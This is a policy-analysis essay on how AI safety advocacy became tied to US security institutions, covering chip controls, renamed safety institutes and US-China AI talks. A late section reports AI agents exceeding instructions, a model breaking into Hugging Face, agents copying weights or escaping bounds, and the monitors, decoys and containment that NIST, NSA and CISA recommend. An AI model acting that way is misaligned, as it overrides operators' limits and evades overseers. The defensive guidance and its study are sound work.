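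The funder was open about its reasons, however. Open Philanthropy's public explanation of the 2019 CSET grant expressed doubts about pursuing technological superiority and cited *Technology Roulette*, a report by the former Navy Secretary Richard Danzig on why superiority is not the same as security. Open Philanthropy had already funded efforts to bring those doubts to the security world. Its *Center for a New American Security — Outreach on Technological Risk* records a $400,352 grant in September 2018 for outreach that Danzig led. According to Open Philanthropy, another grant, of $101,187, supported a CNAS working group in which American, Russian, Chinese and European experts would look for ways to prevent military AI from causing a conflict by mistake. That was a tiny part of what CNAS received, but it would be an odd choice for a funder that only wanted to beat China.

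Both concerns lead to support for chip controls, so that support reveals little about anyone's motives. A licensing rule for American developers is a better test, since it would burden American companies and might shrink their lead. Matheny recommended licensing to the House Science Committee and in the *Washington Post*. Alstott testified in the Senate about existential risks from AI. Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security — AI and Security Projects* lists $116,744 in October 2020 for the work of Paul Scharre of CNAS, who also came to support licensing. Some of the network's most prominent security experts were therefore saying publicly that they feared catastrophe. The critics in Politico complained that Congress was hearing too much about such fears, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the network concealed them.

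Critics also suspected a financial motive. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy was on Anthropic's board, and Matheny had joined the trust that helps oversee the company. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that licensing would entrench the leading companies because few others could comply. Open Philanthropy replied that rules aimed at frontier models would impose costs on those same companies. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, opposed licensing in June 2023, so the network was not simply promoting the company's position on that issue.

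The suspicion of self-interest fits chip controls better. Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep the controls, which hold back its Chinese competitors. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic into philanthropy, and in 2025 he transferred his stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity. This removes most of his personal interest, but the charity still has more to give away when Anthropic does well.

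Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that throughout his career he had wanted the United States to be ahead of China in AI and for the technology to be "safe, secure, and trustworthy". His word alone doesn't prove he was sincere, but I see no good reason in the public record to think that he or the others were faking either concern. The charge is more convincing against individual pitches that left out the safety motive than against the network as a whole.

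### Partisanship

Republicans were attacking the network as partisan well before David Sacks endorsed the claim that former Obama and Biden staff were behind the AI OVERWATCH Act. In September 2024, Ted Cruz wrote to Matheny demanding records of RAND's role in Biden's 2023 AI order. In the letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), he cited Politico's reporting that RAND staff had given the White House substantial drafts, especially for the section requiring developers to report large training runs. He also listed RAND's ties to Open Philanthropy, Horizon and Anthropic, and connected all of this to a supposed Biden administration campaign to censor conservatives.

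The charge of partisanship has some basis. Biden's White House hired several people from CSET, and Moskovitz once announced he was giving $20 million to help defeat Trump. But Horizon has placed more fellows with Republicans in Congress than with Democrats, nine to six by the Washington Examiner's count, and others have gone to the conservative Heritage Foundation.

The claim that Sacks endorsed was a poor description of the chip bill's support in January 2026. Roll Call reports that 15 Republicans had joined Mast as co-sponsors and that he based part of his revised text on technical help from the Trump administration. According to Newsmax, the activist Laura Loomer called the bill "pro-China sabotage disguised as oversight" and warned that a Democratic House could use it to approve chip sales. The bill gave Congress no power to approve sales, and Mast dismissed the criticism as Nvidia's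 lobbying points.

Sacks had his own reason to call the bill partisan, since he was defending the president's freedom to allow sales. Former Biden officials may well have helped with the bill. If they did, the accusation shows that Republicans could use an advocate's past employer against a bill, but it doesn't show that the bill served Democrats.

### Doubts inside the safety community

The alliance also cost advocates some trust among people who shared their fears. In November 2024 a congressional advisory commission on China recommended a program modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AI at least as capable as humans. In an online discussion, some effective altruists blamed their own community because they thought its years of warnings about AI's power had persuaded officials to try to build it before China did. Others answered that the community was not responsible for what a few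 members had argued, and that keeping quiet about AI's power would not have helped.

One participant had thought from the start that work on export controls was harmful and would probably worsen an arms race. This person came to expect the movement's later AI policy work to do more harm than good, partly because effective altruists had celebrated the controls as a great success. The participant said the scandal at FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a major donor to the movement, had played a bigger part.

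In another discussion, a donor's guide praised the Center for AI Safety Action Fund for its national-security work on chips. One reader worried that such language was code for advancing American dominance, with perhaps some mild benefits for safety. This reader still preferred an American lead to a Chinese one and thought any treaty would need security officials to negotiate it. A second participant listed CSET and Horizon among the groups that seemed to care more about American dominance than about preventing catastrophe, but offered only a rough impression as evidence. Critics in Politico had accused the same two groups of being fixated on catastrophe.

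These comments show that the doubts were real, but not how common they were, because the commenters were self-selected. One of them remarked that export controls seemed popular among people who worked on AI policy. According to CryptoRank's summary of Politico's reporting, a RAND employee also raised a concern at a staff meeting in October 2023, fearing that the link to Open Philanthropy could damage RAND's reputation for objectivity.

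### Did it cost them anything in Congress?

The clearest bipartisan reaction came in December 2023, when leaders of the House Science Committee wrote to NIST asking how it would award the new AI Safety Institute's research money, according to Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023). Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* reports that NIST had told committee staff it planned to fund two outside groups without any apparent competition. The letter also cited a RAND study of AI and biological weapons as an example of worrying research that had skipped academic peer review.

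The damage to advocates' credibility was limited. By February 2024, Zoe Lofgren, who had led the letter, and two other signers, Haley Stevens and Jay Obernolte, were asking for an extra $10 million for the institute (Rep. Haley Stevens's office, *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership*, 2024). Young, Heinrich and Rounds, the senators whose fellows Politico had written about, had made a similar request with Maria Cantwell in January (Nextgov, *Lawmakers request extra $10M for NIST AI research*, 2024). A critic could take the senators' request as proof of the fellows' influence, but it doesn't suggest that bad publicity had made the senators wary of the subject.

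Cruz's opposition may have done more damage, because the Senate bill on the institute died within months of his letter to RAND. But most of the letter is about censorship, and he generally dislikes federal AI oversight, so he would probably have opposed the bill even if Open Philanthropy had never funded RAND. RAND's role in the order made it a convenient target for him. Trump's revocation of the order is also hard to blame on the network, since he was cancelling many of Biden's policies at the time.

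No known vote on an AI measure was decided by these accusations, and there seem to be no polls on whether lawmakers or their staff trust the groups involved. Horizon kept growing after the press coverage, and it says every fellow found a placement. Enough offices were therefore willing to take them, though the placements don't show how many offices quietly refused.

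## Which AI risks gained attention, and which lost it?

Critics of the Horizon fellows in Politico's reporting thought Congress was hearing too much about catastrophe and too little about harms AI was already causing, such as biased decisions. Working through security institutions could make that imbalance worse, because they mainly deal with enemies, and many of AI's harms don't involve an enemy.

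Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, model theft and competition with China all fit a security agency's work because each involves a hostile actor that officials can deter, shut out or spy on. Discrimination, job losses, concentration of power and domestic surveillance fit badly. A bank whose software rejects loan applicants because of their race isn't attacking the United States, and a security agency may itself be carrying out the surveillance.

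Loss of control over AI systems could get less attention because it can happen without an enemy, or more because the damage can look just like an attack, as when OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face.

| Risk | Is there a hostile outsider? | Main federal response by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Yes | A classified NSA benchmark; voluntary model testing |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Voluntary model testing |
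| Theft of models | Yes | A duty on the NSA to look for weaknesses |
| Foreign rivals | Yes | Binding controls on chips |
| Loss of control | No | A Pentagon planning committee; voluntary guidance |
| Discrimination | No | Older civil-rights laws, with weaker enforcement since 2025 |
| Job losses | No | Plans for research at the Labor Department |
| Concentration of power | Not usually | Antitrust law; an FTC inquiry into AI partnerships in 2024 |
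| Surveillance at home | No, and the government may be the source | Limits Biden set in 2024 on security agencies' own use of AI |

### What the studies of official language found

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 25 American "speech acts", including government reports, statements by scientists, and articles from CNN and the *New York Times*. They tagged passages with 30 codes, then counted how often each code appeared and checked which ones occurred together. "Security" appeared 1,367 times, "militarization" 575 times and "regulation" 457 times.

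The researchers distinguish between two ways of presenting AI as a security issue. People who use threat language name an adversary and call for urgent, exceptional measures, while those who use risk language describe more diffuse harms and call for precautions within ordinary regulation. In Biden's 2023 executive order, "regulation" made up 20.3% of the codings and "militarization" 1.6%. In the 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, "regulation" made up 3.3% and "militarization" 10.7%, and the researchers counted 696 references to China.

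Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think the difference mostly reflects each body's purpose, but they also consider whether it depends on the president. Most of the threat-focused documents came from Trump's first term and most of the risk-focused ones from Biden's. They had too few documents to separate the two explanations.

Scientists and technical groups usually described AI as a danger to humanity rather than to the United States, and loss of control often enters the debate this way. But Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that every state has its own reasons to fear loss of control, as it does cyberattacks and biological weapons. A government acting only for itself could therefore make other countries safer. For instance, if it made American companies guard their model weights against Chinese spies, the weights would also be harder for criminals to steal. This works only if officials are worried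 about the danger itself, because officials who mostly want to beat a rival have a reason to take more risks.

The study can't show whether the focus on security reduced attention to other subjects, because it drew on government documents that already discussed AI in connection with national security, technological risks or emerging threats. A Labor Department report on automation would probably not have qualified.

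Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared official policy texts from the United States, the European Union and China from 2023 to 2025. They linked terms that appeared within 15 words of each other more often than chance would predict, then counted each term's links. In the American texts, "privacy" appeared 72 times, "discrimination" 49, "surveillance" 42, "security" 25 and "employment" 16. "Discrimination" had as many links as "security", and "privacy" had more.

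American texts associated "safety" most strongly with robustness and reliability, while European texts associated it most with health. Chinese texts associated *anquan*, which means both safety and security, most closely with stability. A security agency can use the American sense, since an unreliable system is also vulnerable, but that sense has little to do with whether a reliable system treats people fairly.

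These counts suggest that civil rights were still a large part of American AI policy. However, Guo and Zhang don't list all their documents or separate Biden's from Trump's. The most common American term was "automated system", with 209 uses. That is the central phrase of the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, so a few documents about rights may account for much of the result.

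Word counts are also a poor guide to what a policy does. NIST's risk management framework discusses harmful bias at length but is voluntary, while the chip rules, which consist largely of technical thresholds, cost Nvidia billions of dollars. A policy's wording can also obscure where its power comes from. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells see the reporting duty in Biden's order as something ordinary politics could produce, much like the duties on drug makers and airlines, but its legal basis was the Defense Production Act. Guo and Zhang acknowledge that official texts describe how governance is supposed to work, which may differ from what agencies do. Finding out which risks lost attention therefore requires looking for projects that agencies stopped.

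### Has military adoption lowered safety standards?

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, are concerned about unreliable military systems, a risk that should fit a security agency's mission very well. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, they argue that talk of an arms race has made officials more willing to accept this risk.

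The argument starts from a risk threshold, the level of risk above which someone has to act. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped invent modern risk analysis, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. He thought experts in a democracy should estimate the risks, and society should decide through its institutions which ones to accept. American regulators developed strict standards this way during the Cold War, despite a real arms race with the Soviet Union.

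Khlaaf and Myers West say AI companies and safety groups have taken over that decision. By their account, these groups use competition with China and speculative existential risks to justify the rapid adoption of systems that would fail established tests. They also say the field has weakened the meaning of engineering terms such as "safety case". Khlaaf and Myers West expect lower standards in either military or civilian use to spread to the other, because the two sets of standards influence each other.

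Hegseth's instruction to worry more about delay than about imperfect alignment supports the critics' account of the Pentagon's priorities. To show that standards have fallen, they would need a case in which the department approved an AI system that its older rules would have rejected. Congress's order for a standard way to assess the department's models could make such cases easier to find. The criticism also applies more to companies selling to the military than to safety advocates who asked for licensing, since licensing would have slowed adoption.

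### What the renamed institutes stopped doing

Supporters and critics of the American and British institutes both saw the removal of "safety" from their names as a sign that priorities had changed. The institutes' mandates partly support that view. When the Commerce Department announced the American institute in November 2023, its planned work included standards for authenticating AI-generated content and testing for emerging risks and known impacts. In June 2025 the department told the renamed center to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as those involving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also wanted the center to help protect American technology from burdensome foreign regulation.

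NIST had already dropped some of the work. In March 2025 *Wired* reported that NIST had sent members of the institute's research consortium a new agreement. The old agreement had encouraged members to help find and fix discriminatory behavior in models, and to develop tools for tracing AI-generated content. The new one left out both tasks and made reducing "ideological bias" a priority. In July the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told NIST to remove references to misinformation, and to diversity, equity and inclusion, from its risk framework.

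The security mandate probably didn't cause these cuts. In April 2025 Trump had told federal agencies to give low priority to cases where a policy disadvantages a racial group or one sex but there is no proof of intent. People often bring this kind of case against biased software, because the developer rarely meant to discriminate. The order wasn't about AI or national security, so the administration would almost certainly have dropped the work on bias whatever the institute was called.

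Some broader work continued after the renaming. NIST (2026) describes three workshops the center held in 2025 on monitoring AI systems already in use, and reports repeated calls for guidance on field studies and incident monitoring. Such guidance could be as useful to a hospital with a faulty diagnostic system as to an intelligence agency. The Action Plan that removed references to misinformation from NIST's framework also recommended more research on controlling AI systems and understanding how they work.

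Britain is a better test of the security frame because its Labour government was not campaigning against diversity policies. The previous Conservative government launched the British institute in November 2023, saying it would study risks ranging from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. In February 2025 Labour's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and announced a new team on criminal misuse. The change came days after Britain and the United States refused to sign the declaration at the Paris AI summit, so the government may have made it partly to please Washington.

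The British institute kept some of its research on AI's effects on society. In December 2025, its researchers and outside colleagues published experiments in *Science*, with nearly 77,000 participants, on how chatbots change people's political opinions. It had also launched a £15 million fund for alignment research that July. The government had named both bias and loss of control as risks in 2023. The institute dropped bias as a focus when it was renamed, while work on loss of control received more money.

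The American center's second renaming is hardly evidence about scope. Trump's order of September 2026, announced in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official language but did not require agencies to alter existing rules or contracts. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* explains the change as an attempt to improve AI's image while Americans worried about their jobs and electricity prices. In a poll the article cites, 71% of respondents preferred stricter guardrails on AI.

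### Who can check the security agencies?

Leicht lists five costs of moving AI into the security world:

- Experts, the public and elected representatives lose influence.
- The move is very hard to reverse.
- Other countries get less access to advanced AI, which could lead to conflict.
- Government control could damage a successful American industry.
- Military competition could encourage developers to cut corners on safety.

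The first drawback comes largely from secrecy. Officials can avoid publicly defending how they balance risks and benefits by calling it a security matter. They can also dismiss outside experts for not having seen what the classified systems can do. The NSA's classified benchmark already leaves outsiders open to this kind of dismissal.

Secrecy is especially harmful when AI systems discriminate, because outsiders often discover the discrimination. In 2018, researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' systems for identifying a person's sex from a photograph. The error rate was as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. They could run these tests because the systems were commercial products that anyone could examine. An outside researcher who suspected a similar fault in a classified system could not test it.

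Trump quickly undid Biden's AI order and the diffusion rule, so the claim that securitization is irreversible is too strong for rules. But Leicht was thinking of secrets, contracts and budgets, which are harder to undo. The "born secret" doctrine for nuclear weapons dates from 1946 and is still in force. A company with a large defense contract will want to keep it, and so will the officials who manage the money.

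Those contracts could also worsen the concentration of power. Leicht thinks the leading AI developers have a motive to encourage securitization, because they can build close ties with the government and pay for strict security, and new competitors would struggle to do either. An advocate who asks the Pentagon to demand high security standards may therefore reduce the risk of theft while helping a few companies dominate the industry.

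### Security as an argument against regulation

Opponents of regulation can use security arguments too. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. His examples include supporters of the moratorium on state AI laws, who warned that without it the United States would lose to China. In March 2025 OpenAI also warned the White House about a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030".

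Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, accepts for the sake of argument that countries are competing over AI. He thinks deregulation makes sense only if an AI lead lasts, regulation slows developers down a lot, and the extra speed makes the country safer, and he disputes all three assumptions.

On the first point, he reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. That roughly fits Epoch AI's estimated average lag of seven months, but scores can also converge because both countries' models are nearing the maximum score on a test. On the second point, he argues that clear rules can reduce uncertainty and encourage investment. Much of the supporting research concerns environmental regulation, and a rule that led carmakers to build cleaner engines may be a poor guide to the effects of a rule that delays an AI model.

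His answer to the third assumption is more persuasive. He argues that without oversight, a country is more exposed to cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term, to biological weapons later, and eventually to AI systems nobody can control. Since these are all dangers to national security, Abiri is using the security frame to argue for regulation, as Gottheimer did with his bill for mandatory model reviews.

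Neither side has won with the argument that America must beat China. Warnings about China did not save the moratorium, and Trump's June 2026 order gave the NSA a role in testing without making the tests compulsory. Advocates who use the argument can't control which conclusion officials draw.

### Agents that act without instruction

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten practices for companies that train and evaluate advanced AI agents. Their publication is the best evidence that security institutions can take loss of control seriously. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes it as the first government effort to advise developers and users on reducing the risks of such agents.

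The agencies defined an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise human oversight or the operator's limits on its task. Actions are "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take them. Unlike an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which someone attacks a computer system, a control incident originates with the AI system itself. The definition also covers actions other than hacking, including unauthorized payments, messages to outsiders and moving machinery.

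The advice is that developers should give an agent only the access it needs, send its internet traffic through a monitored gateway and look for ways it could copy its own weights. They should expect agents to often find and exploit mistakes in these controls. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, they should also plant decoys to catch agents outside their permitted area, and bring in independent auditors to check their controls. They should start or resume training only if senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk. If an agent gets out of bounds, the company should shut it down, preserve the evidence and confirm that its containment works before restarting.

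Much of this advice applies before release, when the reviews under the proposed American AI Security Act might not have begun. The agencies also ask companies to report control incidents and near-misses to NIST's center and the NSA and, where appropriate, to share details with the public as early as feasible. This is some evidence against Leicht's fear of secrecy, although each company decides what to disclose.

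Several earlier documents had treated misbehaving AI as a security problem. In July 2025 RAND researchers described loss of control as an emergency that governments should prepare for, in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025). The America First Policy Institute's *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security* lists misbehaving agents as a security challenge alongside two kinds of hostile attack. In spring 2026 the NSA and agencies in four allied countries published advice that included risks from agents' behavior, according to *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026).

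The summer's accidents may have mattered more than any of these documents. At a workshop in May, before the attack on Hugging Face, NIST officials proposed starting with two projects, one on cyberattacks against AI and another on misuse and malfunction, which they expected to concentrate on harm "particularly to national security and public safety". MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes a later plan that added a separate document on highly capable agents exceeding their instructions. The security framework gave officials a way to include the subject, but the incidents probably made it urgent.

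The framework also influenced the recommended practices, which, according to ExecutiveGov, draw on existing procedures for handling cybersecurity incidents. Developers get advice on containing an agent, but little help in working out why it misbehaved or whether they should build a more capable one. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga objects that the containment advice is written for AI developers, although about half of roughly 30 incidents disclosed between July and October affected someone outside the laboratory. The objection is fair, although his company has an interest in selling protection to those victims.

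The federal definition would cover an escaped AI agent that broke into another company's systems and injured nobody, a case California's reporting duty might miss. But developers can ignore all ten federal practices without penalty, whereas California can fine a company for failing to report an incident its law covers.

Treating AI risk as a security issue narrowed the agenda, most clearly in Britain. In Washington, it mainly affected which work a new administration would keep. Biden's 2023 order covered both weapons and discrimination, so one policy could address both. Under Trump, research on weapons and loss of control survived because officials could defend it as security work, a defense that work on bias lacked. Safety advocates who used security arguments helped keep their own concerns in government. There is little evidence that people working on discrimination would have done better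 without those arguments, but they gained almost nothing from the advocates' alliance with security institutions. That alliance may have harmed efforts to limit surveillance and the concentration of power by giving more influence over AI to the agencies and companies those efforts sought to restrain.

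## What did the approach cost in trust abroad?

Critics worry that security policy used up goodwill that safety diplomacy would later need. A licence requirement can limit what a Chinese company buys, but getting the Chinese government to limit what its own laboratories build would take an agreement with China, the main target of the chip controls. Wider rules would also need the support of American allies, who make much of the world's chipmaking equipment and depend on American models.

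### Geneva and Lima

The first official US–China talks on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed to them the previous November, a month after BIS widened its chip controls. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. Buchanan has named Chhabra among the people who thought through the 2022 controls, so Chinese officials were discussing AI safety with someone who had helped shape the policy they most resented.

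The first meeting of the U.S.-China intergovernmental dialogue on AI produced no specific agreement. Both governments said they had exchanged views on AI's risks. The Americans also raised China's misuse of AI, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), and China stated its "solemn position" on American "restrictions and repression", according to CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024).

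Former American officials mostly blame the Chinese delegation. McGuire writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that the United States sent technical experts to explain the dangers both countries faced, while China sent diplomats who complained about chips. Toner told Wiblin that the Chinese delegates were America specialists who knew almost nothing about AI. An unsigned article, *MAD problem*, cites people familiar with the talks who say the Chinese refused to discuss safety until Washington lifted the controls. That account is hard to reconcile with the two official summaries.

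The White House's attendance list also complicates the story, because it includes China's science ministry, industry ministry and internet regulator as well as the diplomats. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds technical expertise lacking on both sides. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass, who directs the institution's China center, calls the meeting "shambolic" because the two governments arrived with different ideas of the agenda. McGuire worked on the controls himself, so he has some reason to prefer an explanation that blames Beijing.

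In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Jake Sullivan said the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). They made it despite their continuing dispute over export controls. But they probably gave up little by making it, since Sullivan also said nobody feared that either country was about to hand control of its nuclear weapons to AI (Free Malaysia Today, *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons*, 2024). McGuire thinks nuclear weapons are the only military technology for which both governments would willingly give up the advantages of AI.

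### The incident channel of September 2026

The US-China AI talks in Geneva had no second round. A week after the meeting, the Singapore international-affairs school RSIS (2024) warned that a new Trump administration might suspend the talks. Trump's White House showed little interest in them at first. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* describes a year in which chips and computing power dominated official discussions of AI.

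At the Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to resume talks on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was to keep advanced models away from "nonstate actors". The first session was held in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On 25 September the White House announced a regular dialogue and a channel for the two governments to tell each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence" and the Chinese one uses "AI".

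Bessent expected more from the next meeting, saying on 10 November that the United States and China would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later the Commerce Department announced the remote-access rule, which Bessent's department had helped write. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

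China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi nevertheless called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* notes that the Chinese account of the meeting did not mention AI chips. In 2024 Beijing had included its complaint about American restrictions in its summary of the AI talks, but this time it objected separately and let the summit go ahead.

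Bessent said after the summit that the presidents had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the summit includes this, so it is unclear what would count as a major operation or as involvement. Trump said both leaders wanted reasonable AI rules, though he has also rejected "any form of globalist regulation". Reports from Shenzhen don't describe a separate session of the dialogue or indicate whether the incident channel was working.

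### Did the controls make agreement harder?

The argument that the approach damaged trust abroad starts from how badly China wants advanced chips. Once Washington restricts chips in the name of national security, Chinese officials may suspect that safety talks are a way to restrict something else. Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, warned of this before the new dialogue, according to a column in the Jewish World Review. Chinese negotiators may also hope to trade safety promises for chips, and if the Americans refuse, the talks stall.

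Some American analysts accept much of this. In Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*, Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA Group, says that publicly attributing China's progress to theft and loopholes will make technical talks harder. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby calls the export controls "an act of aggression" and would consider loosening them in return for a safety pact.

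If the controls were the main obstacle, diplomacy should have gone better when Washington relaxed them. The record doesn't show that.

| Period | US chip policy | Official AI diplomacy with China |
|---|---|---|
| October–November 2023 | BIS widens the controls | Leaders agree to hold AI talks |
| May 2024 | Controls in force | Geneva meeting, no agreement |
| November–December 2024 | Controls in force, then extended to memory | Statement on nuclear weapons |
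| 2025 | H20 sales stopped, then allowed; H200 approved in December | Largely stalled |
| January–September 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 | Talks resume; incident channel announced |
| November 2026 | Remote-access rule | Spoken understanding on military AI |

The January 2026 relaxation of chip controls came before the agreement to resume talks, but Beijing kept out most of the H200s it could have bought, so access to them probably did little to persuade it. Diplomacy also affected the controls. Trump, asked before he left for Shenzhen how hard to press Beijing, said he didn't think "you want to insult China just before you get there", and American media reported that he had put off tougher chip limits.

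The chip controls probably make it harder for China to accept a limit on training, which is a narrower and more plausible version of the claim. So far the United States and China have agreed on a dialogue, an alert channel and human control of some military decisions, none of which limits what a laboratory may train or release. A limit on training would require China to stop catching up, and the request would come from the country that had already restricted its access to chips.

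Disputes over Taiwan explain some of the worst breaks in communication. In August 2022, two months before the first broad chip controls, Beijing suspended climate talks and several military channels because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, had visited the island. In July 2024, two months after the Geneva talks, China suspended talks on nuclear arms control and cited American weapons sales to Taiwan. It could suspend talks on AI for the same reason, whatever BIS did. But Taiwan doesn't explain why Chinese delegates in Geneva wanted to discuss chips.

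Trade is harder to separate from the controls because chip sales are the subject of a trade dispute. The AI dialogue is now part of the trade negotiations, so a quarrel over tariffs or rare earths could interrupt it. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* gives 10 January as the next deadline for extending the two countries' trade truce.

Toner says China uses the talks themselves as a bargaining chip. American officials usually want to talk more than their Chinese counterparts do, so Beijing can suspend a channel and ask for something in return for restoring it. On this view, China would have demanded a concession even without chip controls. McGuire disagrees about which side is more eager to talk, and says Beijing had long sought an AI dialogue as a way of getting American technology. The controls could still have played a part under either account,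 because they gave China something specific to demand.

The Americans also had reasons to distrust China. In 2015 Xi promised Obama that China would stop stealing trade secrets from American companies. Toner says the consensus is that the theft resumed within months, and that many officials who now work on AI remember this because they used to work on cybersecurity.

Weak concern about advanced AI was probably a bigger obstacle to negotiation than any of these disputes. In September 2025 Toner saw very little agreement among American or Chinese officials about whether artificial general intelligence was possible soon, or dangerous. Diplomats can't negotiate a solution to a problem their leaders don't believe in. Singer (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that by the following May, the Shanghai AI Lab had developed its own tests for extreme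 risks, and American models were finding software flaws that experts had missed for decades. Bessent was warning about attacks on American banks. Trump and Xi agreed that month to resume talks, while the ban on selling China the best chips stayed in place.

The depth of China's concern is still open to doubt. Ryan Fedasiuk, a former Biden official, considers it a performance meant to embarrass the Americans. Even a government that is concerned may lack the means to act. The Asia Society analysis describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both capitals, where the people who can test a model have little power, which is held by people who can't. CAISI fits that description well, and China has no agency clearly in charge of judging frontier risks. Even with chips off the agenda, the two governments would struggle to find offices able to agree on a threshold and enforce it.

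Unofficial contacts suffered less. Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a dialogue on AI and national security for seven years, through every round of chip controls. David Edelman, a participant from MIT, says the dialogue depends on mutual interest because the governments don't trust each other. Participants can explore ideas that officials are free to disown, but they can't commit their governments to anything.

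### Toolmakers and country tiers

American pressure on allies began with the companies that make chipmaking machines, above all ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Early in 2023 both governments agreed to restrict sales of advanced equipment. Japan's rules took effect that July and the Dutch rules in September. Neither government named China as the target, but it was widely understood to be. Three days after the Netherlands published its rules, Beijing announced that it would require licences to export gallium and germanium, metals used in chips and other electronics. Many observers read this as retaliation, which would mean that allies bore some of the consequences of a policy Washington had designed.

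The Dutch cooperated, with some resistance. The government partly revoked a licence for ASML's shipments to China around the start of 2024, reportedly after an American request. In September 2024 it took over the licensing of two older ASML machines that Washington had been controlling directly. This kept Dutch policy close to American policy, but ASML would now apply to The Hague instead of Washington for those licences. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, complained that month that the American restrictions looked increasingly motivated by economics.

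Both countries kept their controls, and in return the United States exempted them from a new rule on foreign-made equipment that December. That looks more like grudging cooperation than a loss of trust. The MATCH Act could strain that cooperation, because Congress would impose rules on allied companies if their governments didn't agree.

The diffusion rule offended countries that had done nothing to help China. Its top tier had 18 partners, including only ten of the European Union's 27 members. Poland, a NATO ally that hosts American troops, was among the 17 that faced limits on chip imports. Two members of the European Commission replied that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk. The Trump administration dropped the rule before companies had to comply, so although countries complained, there is little sign that purchases changed.

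### The loss of access in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models by "any foreign national", inside or outside the United States. The order, which followed a dispute over a flaw in the models' safeguards, made no exception for allies. Anthropic couldn't easily separate foreign users from American ones, so it cut off everyone. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, concludes that allied users had learned the US government could cut off their access to a frontier model overnight.

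The cut-off strengthened the case for depending less on American AI, but several governments and companies were already trying to do so. RUSI points to the European Commission's new package on technological sovereignty, which includes a proposed law to expand cloud and AI infrastructure. It also describes a British industrial group, including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK, that planned a "fully sovereign" frontier model. Both announcements came at around the time of the order, but a package of European laws takes many months to prepare. The Commission had proposed €20 billion for large AI computing centers in February 2025, and Latin America's Latam-GPT project launched its model in February 2026.

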